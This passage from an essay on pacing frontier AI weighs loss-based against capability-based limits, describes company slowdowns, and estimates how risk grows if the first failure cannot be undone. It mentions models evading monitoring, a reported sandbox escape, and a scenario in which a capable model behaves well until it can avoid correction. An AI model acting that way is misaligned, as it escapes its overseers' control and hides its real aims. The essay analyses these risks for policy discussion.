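GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but very different capabilities, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower on the index. A limit on loss that blocked GPT-4.5 would have allowed o3. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not exact values. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

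That seems a better basis for a limit, but it is harder to agree on. Boiler inspectors could limit pressure because they knew that too much of it bursts a boiler, and they could read the pressure off a gauge. Nobody knows at what loss or AECI a model becomes dangerous.

Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin). The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace AI, and harder to get every leading developer to agree. The need for agreement also slowed the replacement of MD5 and SHA-1, although those who switched late mostly endangered themselves and their own users.

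Companies have also slowed down on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, and delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei had earlier called for 60. In the illustration above, with *a* = 4, a six-week delay clears about half a year's work from a ten-year backlog. Delays of this length can give companies time to fix known problems in one model, but they would have to be much longer or happen repeatedly to reduce the backlog substantially.

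### If the first failure can't be undone

Society survived the failures in all the historical cases. Thalidomide did irreversible damage to thousands of children, but doctors, regulators and companies could still change the rules afterwards. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control away from people, so that nobody could correct the mistake.

People who expect that we will still be able to learn from failures can point out that serious failures usually follow smaller ones. The Hugging Face break-in exposed weak isolation before a more capable model could exploit it, and OpenAI paused training after a sandbox escape without waiting for someone to get hurt. Cryptographers learn from attacks on weakened ciphers that nobody uses. Evaluators can likewise set up small, contained versions of a dangerous situation, and AI may give them better tools for studying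 what went wrong.

The opposing argument is that the lessons may not carry over to the systems that matter most. A weak model that wants to avoid correction will probably try something clumsy and get caught, and its developers will train it to stop. A stronger model might behave well until it can succeed, and its good record would look like evidence that the training had worked. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a box that can hold something much smarter than its builders.

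A short record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 15 model generations without an irreversible failure would still be compatible with a risk of about 20 per cent per generation. That calculation assumes every generation is equally dangerous, and later ones may well be more dangerous.

The length of the lag matters much more if failures are irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model carries a 1 per cent chance of such a failure until assurance catches up. With a new model every four months, the total risk would be about 6 per cent over a two-year lag and about 45 per cent over a twenty-year lag. If the failures were survivable, people could expect to learn from each one and reduce the risk. People can still learn about an irreversible failure from smaller ones, but only if the smaller ones happen first and resemble it.
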